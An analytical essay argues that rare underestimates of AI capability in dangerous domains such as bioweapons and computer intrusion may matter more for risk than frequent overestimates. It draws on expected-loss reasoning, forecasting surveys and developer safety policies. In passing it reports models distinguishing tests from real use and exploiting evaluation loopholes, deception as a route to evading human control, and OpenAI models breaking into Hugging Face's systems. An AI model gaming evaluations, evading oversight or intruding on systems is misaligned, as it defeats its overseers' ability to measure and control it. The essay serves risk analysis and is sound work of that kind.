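# Why rare underestimates of AI capability may matter more for risk than frequent overestimates

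## The argument and the errors it compares

The argument is that risk from AI depends on the few cases in which a deployed model proves more capable than its developer believed, in a field where capability can do great harm. Developers, buyers and researchers often misjudge what AI systems can do, and many of the errors that attract comment are overestimates. Some observers infer from these errors that people also exaggerate the dangers of AI, but that does not follow if risk depends on the rare underestimates.

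Two hypothetical cases show the contrast. In the first, a software company advertises that its new assistant can answer a firm's customers without supervision. The assistant makes up refund rules, and the firm goes back to its human staff within a month, having wasted some money and annoyed some customers. In the second, a developer tests a new language model, concludes that it gives a beginner no real help in producing a dangerous virus, and releases it with few filters on what users may ask and little monitoring of what they do. Six months later, somebody finds that the same model can help a beginner a great deal when given a search tool and more careful instructions. Anyone who discovered this earlier could have been using the model that way for up to six months.

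### Whose error, and about what

The virus case contains an upward miss, in which a model can do more than a named observer had estimated. The refund case contains an overestimate, in which a model can do less. Both definitions specify the observer because the same system can exceed a forecaster's estimate from last year, match its developer's measurements from last week, and fall short of what the public expected after watching the launch video. Both also require a stated estimate, such as a test score or a prediction that the model can or cannot do a particular task. A general feeling that a product would be revolutionary is too vague for its error to be measured.

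Arguments about hype tend to run together marketing claims, forecasts of future models, and a developer's safety assessment of a model it already has.

Companies use marketing to sell their products, and they may not believe what it claims. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes OpenAI advertising future systems that could have "power beyond any technology yet created". Claims that AI is dangerous can serve the same purpose as claims that it is useful. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, executives of AI companies talk up the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. If that is right, an executive's warnings are poor evidence of danger, and we can learn little from them about what the company's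 engineers found when they tested the model.

A forecast miss is an error about what future models will be able to do by some date. A safety assessment concerns a model the developer already has, so staff can question it, give it tools and watch what it does. An evaluation miss occurs when people are still wrong about what an existing model can do after testing it. Both kinds of miss can be overestimates or underestimates.

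The difference matters a good deal for risk because testing can correct a forecast miss before it hurts anyone. If a developer finds that a new model is stronger than expected, it can delay the release until it has better safeguards. A badly surprised developer may not have those safeguards ready, so a forecast miss is still a problem even when testing catches it. An evaluation miss, however, has already got past the test that should have caught it, and the developer relies on the mistaken result when deciding whether to release the model.

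*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak link between a model's test results and its usefulness or risk in the world. According to the report, test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because tests leave out much of the messiness of real work. Tests could also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

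*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ for the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the settings under assessment, and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ for those that testers have adequately characterised. Anything in the first set but not the second can lead to an evaluation miss. A developer may credit the model with a skill that it shows only on the test, or overlook a skill that the test never required. The paper also separates ability from propensity, since proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it. An upward miss, as defined above, concerns only ability.

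Most underestimates of capability are harmless. If a model writes better sonnets than its developer expected, nobody is endangered. The argument therefore applies only to dangerous domains, fields in which added capability can cause very large harm, such as virology or computer intrusion. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable general models, gives more examples: helping a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out computer attacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". Weapons and computer attacks are less contested than the other examples, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers' published safety frameworks cover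 both.

### The premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Risk depends on expected loss, which weights the size of each possible loss by its probability. The number of errors people make does not measure it.
2. An upward miss can leave a dangerous model in use without adequate safeguards.
3. Such misses occur in dangerous domains often enough to matter.

Therefore a record dominated by hype does not show the risk to be small.

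The argument concludes only that a record of disappointing AI products does not settle how serious the risk is. The point about expected loss provides most of the support, because a tally of such products leaves out how bad the worst error would be. The claim about frequency is needed for the stronger conclusion that rare underestimates matter *more* than frequent overestimates. That conclusion requires showing that underestimates happen in the fields where they would do harm. Otherwise, someone could accept that the hype record proves nothing and still think the risk negligible on other grounds.

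The claim that a dangerous model could slip through usually rests on what *Frontier AI Regulation* calls the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model may turn out to have a dangerous skill that nobody predicted or noticed, whether its developer is still building it or has already released it. The paper gives several reasons. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly (the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute this). A general model might do well at too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its developer expected. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) takes up the same problem and concludes that some capabilities are discovered long after deployment.

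All this is much better evidence that underestimates can occur in dangerous domains than that they occur there often enough to matter. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* itself judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. How often such underestimates occur is an empirical question, and evidence of sudden gains in arithmetic or in answering questions in Farsi does little to answer it.

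The argument also depends on the word "adequate", because a developer who underestimates a model but still guards it heavily has made an error without creating much danger. Opponents of the argument build on this possibility, and their case should be stated just as explicitly.

1. Developers habitually expect more of their models than the models deliver.
2. The habit carries over into their safety assessments, so that their errors there are mostly overestimates too.
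3. A developer who overestimates a model's dangers guards it more heavily than necessary, and the surplus protection covers most of the upward misses that do occur.
4. Unnecessary precautions have real costs.

The record of hype is therefore some evidence that underestimates of AI capability pose little risk, and further precautions against them may do more harm than good.

This argument is stronger than simply inferring safety from hype because it supplies a mechanism. It is also consistent with all of the first argument's claims about expected loss. O'Shaughnessy gives the mechanism some support when he warns that developers may let their own marketing influence their perceptions. But his concern is their forecasts of how the technology will evolve. His warning leaves open whether the same optimism would persist in a laboratory test, where a model either completes the task or does not.

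Recent practice fits the claim about surplus protection somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Treating a model as dangerous for this reason is precautionary classification. A developer who does this may be acting on the worse possibility because it is unsure, not because it has overestimated the model.

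O'Shaughnessy mentions proposals to make companies obtain a government licence before they train an advanced system. He argues that such a rule would make it hard for small firms and open-source projects to compete with large companies, and that a belief in imminent superintelligence could make the rule seem worthwhile when it is not. Overestimates can also damage credibility. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that if people keep announcing artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, the world will ignore later warnings, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. This is a slightly awkward argument against caution, since the harm he describes is that people will take too few precautions later. But it is a reason to think that a false alarm, a precaution taken against a danger that was not there, can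 do harm beyond the burden of the precaution itself.

The two arguments disagree about whether a habit of overestimating capability protects against a rare underestimate. A developer can overestimate nine models out of ten and still badly underestimate the tenth. If the tenth model is the dangerous one, the earlier overestimates help only to the extent that they led the developer to install safeguards that were still in place when that model came out.

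### Whether overestimates do dominate the record

Both arguments take it for granted that the record consists mostly of hype. Surveys of forecasters give some reason to doubt that.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents the most direct challenge. Through the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) for numerical forecasts about AI each month. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The institute concluded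 that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

The finding is real, but it comes from a small test. A reader noted in a comment under the post that the set held 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

Other surveys provide stronger evidence of the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares them with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three written benchmarks, experts had given the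 actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the result.

A later case concerns the longest software task that a model can complete with 80% success, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which runs the measurement, reported a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

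Errors are less one-sided among forecasters who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human reference = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
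| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median was close to the mark on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, with the largest benchmark error in computer security. These forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during the year, and OpenAI raised it. That is weaker evidence of an upward miss than it looks. Events with a 30% chance do happen, and a rating records a company's judgement, caution included. (Forecasts about virology in particular are a stranger case, with experts wrong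 in both directions.)

Individual forecasters' records also differ from the median. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the same survey, graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world usefulness. In the same year, then, models exceeded the median forecast on some tests but fell short of Cotra's expectations, so a single count of "overestimates" could not describe both records.

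The conventional wisdom she mentions would resolve much of the dispute. Benchmark scores can rise faster than experts predict while products built on the models disappoint buyers. In that case, the critic of hype and the Forecasting Research Institute are both right about different estimates. The revenue figures fit this explanation less well, since customers paid nearly twice what the median forecaster had expected, though sales only indirectly measure whether a product does what its maker claimed.

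These surveys compare forecasts with later results, so they do not measure evaluation misses. A forecaster's error about next year's model does not show how often developers misjudge the model they have just tested. So neither a surprising result on a programming benchmark nor a failed product launch proves whether dangerous capabilities are getting past safety tests.

The premise about hype is therefore doubtful, at least for benchmarks, but the argument about risk does not depend on rejecting it. Even if overestimates outnumber underestimates by as wide a margin as any critic of the industry believes, in safety assessments as well as in advertising, the question remains how much harm the rare underestimates do when they occur in a dangerous domain. This assumption is the least favourable one for the argument.

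## Why the number of errors does not measure the risk

Suppose a developer makes a hundred errors about how dangerous its models are, 99 of them overestimates and one an underestimate. Each overestimate costs a million dollars in unnecessary safeguards. If the underestimate leads to a billion dollars of damage, it accounts for about 91% of the total cost of the errors. If it leads to only ten million dollars of damage, the overestimates account for about 91% instead. The ratio of overestimates to underestimates is 99 to one in both cases, so it does not show which kind of error costs more in total.

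The two situations differ in the loss ratio, which is the loss from one unguarded dangerous deployment divided by the loss from one precaution. The ratio is 1,000 in the first situation and 10 in the second. At a ratio of 99, the single underestimate would cause exactly as much loss as all the overestimates together.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A developer has to act before it knows which kind of error it is making. Say that a precaution, such as closer monitoring of users or a delayed release, costs $C$, and that releasing a dangerous model without it leads to a loss of $L$. The developer thinks the model is dangerous with probability $p$. If it takes the precaution, and the precaution works, it pays $C$ and loses nothing more, whether or not the danger was there. If it does without, its expected loss is $pL$. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when

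$$pL > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The threshold $C/L$ is one divided by the loss ratio. At a loss ratio of 100, a developer should guard any model it thinks has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, even if the model is very probably harmless.

The assumption that the precaution prevents the whole loss is a strong one. If it prevents only a fraction $e$ of the loss, the developer still expects to lose $(1-e)pL$ after taking it, and the threshold rises to $C/(eL)$. For example, if the precaution prevents half the loss, the probability of danger must be twice as high before the precaution is worth taking.

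Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when to issue a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth ten dollars, when they run to the hillside, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth 200 dollars each. The run costs 60 dollars and the attack 600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. The villagers could then answer every warning without ending up worse off, even if nine out of ten were false. If an attack cost a hundred times as much as a run, they could answer up to 99 false alarms for each real attack without ending up worse off.

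Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this arithmetic to explain why the body raises so many false alarms, such as panic attacks. If running from a lion uses 100 calories and failing to run loses 10,000, an animal should run from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms, but the share would be that high only if every noise it fled from were right at the 1% threshold. Some noises make a lion much more likely, which lowers the share. Roulston and Smith calculate the share for a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With a warning threshold of 10%, 45% of the warnings are false. The number of false alarms that a sensible policy produces therefore depends on how often the evidence is nearly conclusive, as well as on the loss ratio.

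A run of false alarms is also weak evidence that the person raising them has misjudged the odds. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, has the boy shout only that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers take each peaceful day as proof that he is an alarmist, and on the third day a wolf eats them all. Even if 5% is exactly right, twenty such warnings in a row will pass without a wolf more than a third of the time. (The calculation leaves out the credibility that false alarms can cost, which can justify a higher threshold.)

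### How sensitive the alarm should be

A developer usually starts with test results rather than a probability, and must decide how worrying a result has to be before it acts. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this kind of decision with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their illustration, normal eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some patients and alarm some healthy people. Lowering the cutoff catches more cases but also alarms more healthy people. Reducing one error without increasing the other requires a test on which the two groups overlap less.

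The same holds for a test of dangerous capabilities. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models it flags. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged models that are harmless, which can be much higher when most models are harmless.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) draw a hypothetical curve of the choices open to a skilled forecaster. At one setting, the forecaster catches 50% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 16%. At more sensitive settings, the forecaster catches 84% with a false-alarm rate of 50%, or 99% with a rate of 90%. The last few dangers are hard to catch without many more false alarms because they look so much like harmless cases.

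A developer can choose a setting by comparing total losses. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, that each alarm leads to a precaution, and that the precaution always works. Count the loss from each precaution as 1 and the loss from each dangerous model that gets through as $R$, the loss ratio. Out of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. At the 50% setting, the developer takes precautions with five dangerous models and about 158 harmless ones, and lets the other five dangerous models through, for a total loss of about $163 + 5R$. Without any alarms, all ten dangerous models get through, for a total loss of $10R$. The alarm therefore reduces the total loss when $R$ is above about 33. The other comparisons work the same way.

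| Policy | Dangerous models guarded (of 10) | Harmless models guarded (of 990) | Total cost | Cheapest at a loss ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | $10R$ | under 33 |
| 50% setting | 5 | 158 | $163 + 5R$ | 33 to 100 |
| 84% setting | 8.4 | 495 | $503 + 1.6R$ | 100 to 265 |
| 99% setting | 9.9 | 891 | $901 + 0.1R$ | 265 to 991 |
| Alarm for every model | 10 | 990 | $1{,}000$ | over 991 |

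At a loss ratio of 500, the 99% setting has the lowest total loss of the five policies, about 951, compared with 1,303 at the 84% setting and 5,000 with no alarms. Yet anybody who read the developer's records would think it absurdly nervous, because about 99% of the alarms are false and it takes 90 needless precautions for every one that it needed.

The settings in the table are only three points on a continuous curve. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best point, in terms of the curve's slope $S$, which is the number of percentage points that the hit rate gains when the false-alarm rate rises by one point. For the example above, it becomes

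$$S = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{C}{L - C} = \frac{99}{R - 1}.$$

The developer should keep making the alarm more sensitive until the slope falls to $S$. At a loss ratio of 100, $S$ is 1, so the developer should stop when one more percentage point of false alarms adds only one more percentage point of hits, which happens somewhere between the 50% and 84% settings. At a loss ratio of 991, the developer should continue until one more point of false alarms adds only a tenth of a point of hits. A higher proportion of dangerous models would also lower $S$, since each extra alarm would be more likely to catch one.

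The test is also most useful at a loss ratio of 100. With 1% of models dangerous, a developer with no test would face a cost of 1,000 whether it guarded every model or none, while either the 50% or the 84% setting reduces the cost to about 663. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, states more generally that a forecast is most valuable when the ratio of cost to loss equals the frequency of the event. Its value at that point, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 34% here. At much higher loss ratios, the developer guards nearly every model, and the test saves it very little.

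With a worse test, guarding every model becomes the best policy at a lower loss ratio. Tetlock and colleagues draw a second curve for less skilled forecasters, who need false-alarm rates of 31%, 67% and 96% to catch the same shares of dangers. If a developer's test were only that good, guarding no models would have the lowest expected loss up to a loss ratio of about 62, and guarding every model would have the lowest from about 397 instead of 991. So a developer that guards every model may be doing so because its test is poor, even if it hasn't overestimated its models.

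The example also makes the generous assumption that the developer knows its own hit rate. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a mathematical model of such testing to simulate two failures: estimates of the danger can become biased, or testers can notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. The paper attributes both to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between laboratories. When the loss ratio is high, such a failure can greatly increase losses. Suppose that a developer believes it is at the 99% setting but really catches 84% of dangerous models, with the same number of false alarms. At a loss ratio of 500, its losses rise from about 951 to about 1,700, nearly all because 1.5 more dangerous models per thousand get through. The developer would lose less by ignoring the test and guarding every model.

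### What a record of false alarms is evidence of

A sound policy can thus produce a record that consists almost entirely of false alarms, but such a record does not show that a policy is sound. If 99% of models are harmless, alarms raised at random will also be false 99% of the time. To tell a careful developer from one who raises alarms at random, you need to know how many dangerous models each let through, which a count of false alarms leaves out.

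Hype is even weaker evidence of a careful policy, because most of it never involves an alarm. An overestimate becomes a false alarm only when it prompts someone to take a precaution. When marketers exaggerate what a product can do, customers usually respond by buying it, as did the firm whose new assistant made up refund rules. The marketers might well have made the same claim whatever the company's safety tests had found. We therefore cannot excuse hype as a side effect of vigilance, or assume that a company which exaggerates its products has sensitive alarms. People who worry about upward misses also cannot count failed products as the false alarms that their rule predicts, and would need a record of actual precautions instead.

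### When a few losses make up most of the total

Dangerous models that get through can cause very different losses, though we have treated those losses as equal so far. One model might lead to a failed attack and another to an epidemic. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that forecasting whether an event will happen is a different task from bearing its consequences. The forecast has two possible outcomes, but a war or an epidemic can be almost any size. Taleb describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. The bet is consistent with the trader's forecast because a fall, though unlikely, would be very large.

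Another of Taleb's examples shows how a forecaster can be right and still lose a lot of money. A fund earns $1 - x^2$ each day, where $x$ is the size of that day's price movement, and it predicts that movements will average less than 1. In one week, prices move by 1 on five days and stay still on two, and the fund earns 2. In another week, prices stay still for six days and then move by 5, and the fund loses 18. The average movement is about 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times, and scoring the fund by its forecasts would not reveal the loss.

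Let $K$ be the smallest loss that counts as a disaster. A forecaster who multiplies the probability of a disaster by $K$ leaves out the amount by which disasters exceed $K$. Taleb calculates that this omission hardly matters when losses follow a bell curve. If only one loss in a thousand exceeds $K$, the true expected loss from disasters is less than 10% above the forecaster's figure.

It matters a great deal for fat-tailed losses, which are so unevenly distributed that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Taleb's main example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$. The smaller the number $a$, the more of the total comes from extreme cases. The average loss among disasters is then $K$ plus their average excess over $K$:

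$$K + \int_K^\infty \left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{a} dx \;=\; K + \frac{K}{a-1} \;=\; K\,\frac{a}{a-1}.$$

With $a = 3$, the average disaster is 1.5 times as large as the smallest. With $a = 1.15$, it is about 7.7 times as large. In that case, if the smallest disaster kills 1,000 people, the average one kills about 7,700.

The ratio $a/(a-1)$ holds only if losses above $K$ follow the Pareto pattern, harm grows in proportion to the size of the event, and $a$ is greater than 1. As $a$ approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. At 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, so the formula no longer applies. Taleb does not estimate $a$ for accidents involving AI, so the figure of 7.7 is an illustration of how large the correction could be, not a measurement.

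If losses from AI did have such a tail, the best policy could change. Suppose a developer sets $L$ at the smallest loss it would call a disaster, which is 100 times the cost of a precaution. It then guards any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, and in the worked example it finds the 50% and 84% settings equally good. But if $a$ is 1.15, its average loss is about 767 times the cost of a precaution, so the threshold should be about 0.13% and the 99% setting is the cheapest.

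Experience does little to prevent this mistake. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) describes a distribution with milder tails than the Pareto, in which 85% of observations fall below the average and half fall below 13% of the average. A developer who estimated $L$ from the typical past accident would usually set it far too low.

When harms have fat tails, a person can also overestimate the probability of a disaster and still underestimate the expected loss, as Taleb notes. For example, someone might think that 2% of models would cause a disaster after release and that a disaster would kill 1,000 people on average, when the true figures are 1% and 7,700. This person would expect 20 deaths per model, when the correct figure is 77. A critic who checked only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that this person exaggerates the danger.

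### Whether anyone can set an alarm without probabilities

Taleb and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about threats to survival. Writing about pandemics, they argue that when losses are extremely fat-tailed, even a warning system's hit and false-alarm rates can't be trusted, because the cases that matter most are so rare. They would therefore reverse the burden of proof and ask for evidence that something is harmless. For example, they argue that a passenger who is unsure whether the pilot can fly should get off the plane while that is still possible.

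They limit this demand to risks whose losses are multiplicative as well as fat-tailed, and acknowledge that there are "frivolous risk claims", just as there are frivolous lawsuits. In a multiplicative process, each case causes more cases. A thousand extra deaths from infection therefore suggest many more to come, unlike a thousand extra deaths from car crashes. A virus that someone built with the help of an AI model would belong to this class if it spread between people. Computer intrusions are harder to classify, since a program that copies itself can spread like an infection, while a break-in at a single company may go no further.

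Taleb and his co-authors also dismissed forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, as a "masquerade" for extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the research that made "superforecasters" famous, which Tetlock helped run, was never meant to address such risks. They wanted to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, about events that were between 10% and 90% likely. They accept that their methods may do little for much rarer events.

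Tetlock and colleagues mainly object that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. They say forecasters supply the curve and policymakers decide where on it to set the alarm, which is a value judgement about how bad each of the two errors is. But a policymaker cannot dismiss a risk claim as frivolous without judging it less likely than the claims that deserve attention. If nobody may make that judgement, anyone with a vocal following and a worst-case story can block a technology. Tetlock and colleagues mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as targets of such stories, and ask how improbable a story must be before even a specialist in extreme events would reject it.

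Under the $C/L$ rule, if $L$ is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any precaution is worth taking against any danger that is not impossible. A developer would have to guard every model forever. It could not follow this policy consistently, because someone else could describe a worst case that results from withholding a useful model, and the two worst cases would require opposite precautions.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer that the probability of a disaster and the expected loss from disasters are different mathematical objects, and that skill at forecasting the first "provides no information" about the second. If disasters become rarer but much worse, their probability falls while the expected loss can rise. The paper's new result is that a small error in a probability can become an enormous error, and under some conditions an unlimited one,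 in the size of loss calculated from it. The paper also rejects the term "false positives" in insurance and risk management, though it accepts the term in medicine.

The claim of "no information" is too strong. In Taleb's own Pareto example, the expected loss from disasters is the probability of a disaster multiplied by $K\,a/(a-1)$, so halving the probability halves the expected loss if $K$ and $a$ stay the same. Taleb and his co-authors do show that the probability is not enough on its own, and that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not prove that a forecaster can estimate the size of extreme losses. Their new result has less bearing on a developer, who usually wants to know how likely a particular model is to cause a particular kind of harm, rather than what loss matches a given probability. The complaint about "false positives" has a similar weakness. Losses may come in every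 size, but a developer either takes a given precaution or does not, and some of the precautions it takes will be needless.

The reply also asks whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. By the $C/L$ rule, the change matters only for precautions with a loss ratio between about 5.9 and 6.7, and there may be none. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen a more favourable example, asking what a prudent American president would have done differently in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That change would justify every effective precaution with a loss ratio between 10 and 100. A better estimate is useful when the correction is large enough to cross the threshold for a precaution that someone could actually take.

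The objection about the veto still holds. Taleb and colleagues estimate that $a$ is well below 1 for pandemics and wars, so in theory these losses have no finite average. In practice, a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are, so $L$ is enormous but finite. The threshold is therefore tiny but above zero, and a developer still has to judge which side of it a model falls on. Limiting the strictest precautions to fat-tailed, multiplicative dangers does not remove the need for this judgement. Pandemics may well belong to that class, but that does not show how likely a particular language model is to help someone start one.

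The worked example assumed that 1% of models are dangerous. If only one model in 100,000 were dangerous, the 50% setting would be worth using only if the loss ratio were above about 32,000, and a developer with a lower ratio would do best to raise no alarms. A high loss ratio therefore cannot justify precautions without at least a rough estimate of how often dangerous models occur.

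## How a dangerous model could be deployed unknowingly

A low estimate of a model's abilities leads to harm only if several other things happen, one after another.

1. The developer estimates that the model can do less in a dangerous domain than it really can.
2. Further testing does not correct the estimate.
3. The developer would have decided differently if it had known the true level.
4. The developer chooses safeguards to suit the low estimate.
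5. Somebody uses the capability, or the model acts on it, before anyone finds the error.

If each of the last four steps followed from the one before it half the time, one low estimate in 16 would end in harm. The real proportions are unknown, and they are probably correlated, since a developer in a hurry may skimp on both testing and monitoring.

### Where the chain can break

Further testing can correct an underestimate when a second team tries something the first did not. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks, provides for outside evaluations and for monitoring after release, either of which might reveal an ability that Google's own testers missed.

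Knowing a model's true capability level would often not have changed the decision to deploy it. Google's policy is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a developer thinks a model is far below such a level when it is just below, the safeguards are the same either way. The policy also lets Google consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. A developer who agrees might release the model even with a correct estimate. People could still come to harm, but the underestimate would not be the cause.

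If Google's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the capability levels in Google's policy, Google treats the risk as acceptable and can deploy the model. This is reasonable when the assessment is right, but an underestimate removes the reason for extra safeguards. Underestimates have less effect when a developer keeps existing safeguards in place from one model to the next. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters on what the model will answer, against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic applies these protections to a new model by default, underestimating that model's biology capabilities matters less, at least until the model can help expert teams develop novel weapons, for which the policy sets a higher threshold.

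Finally, an attacker has to find what the testers missed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think testers can probably outperform amateurs, partly because testers may have versions of the model without safety training. They are less confident that testers can outperform a well-funded state. A model acting on its own is an even harder case, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

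If testing catches an underestimate before release, the error does not have to affect the release decision. Suppose a developer expects its next model to complete 30% of a set of intrusion tasks, then measures 70%. It can choose safeguards based on the 70%. If the measurement is accurate and the developer waits until those safeguards are in place, its release decision is as sound as if the forecast had been right.

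A model can also cause harm during training and testing, when staff run it before they have finished measuring its capabilities. A test before release comes too late to prevent this harm. OpenAI found that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore extends the company's work on safeguards to every stage of training.

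### Why a test can read low

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only mean that the testers went about it the wrong way. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because testers have no way to confirm that they have seen the best a model can do.

The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer security tasks. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better "scaffolding", the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and 100% when it could try several times. The difference came entirely from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance in a test.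 The example is old for this field, and few gaps are likely to be so wide, but anyone who had relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 14 or more.

Developers have found milder mistakes in their own testing. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps.

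Outside researchers face a bigger problem because they often test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of capability. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 measured papers that do give it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Among full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

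These figures concern academic papers, and a developer testing its own newest model does not have the same lag. They do suggest that a reader who relies on published studies will tend to think AI less capable than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortcomings can add up. If nine features of a test setup each let a model show 95% of what it could do, and their effects simply multiply, the test captures 63% of its ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. (In practice, as they point out, the features interact, and one can make up for another.)

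Good elicitation does not help with a task that nobody thought to test. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete cyberattack on its own in the company's tests, and that OpenAI cautioned that no evaluation can cover every real situation. Testers also leave some tasks out on purpose because, as Bengio and colleagues note, measuring a dangerous ability directly might require asking a model to do part of the work of developing a weapon. Testers can use a safer task instead, but how well the result reflects the dangerous ability depends on how similar the two tasks are.

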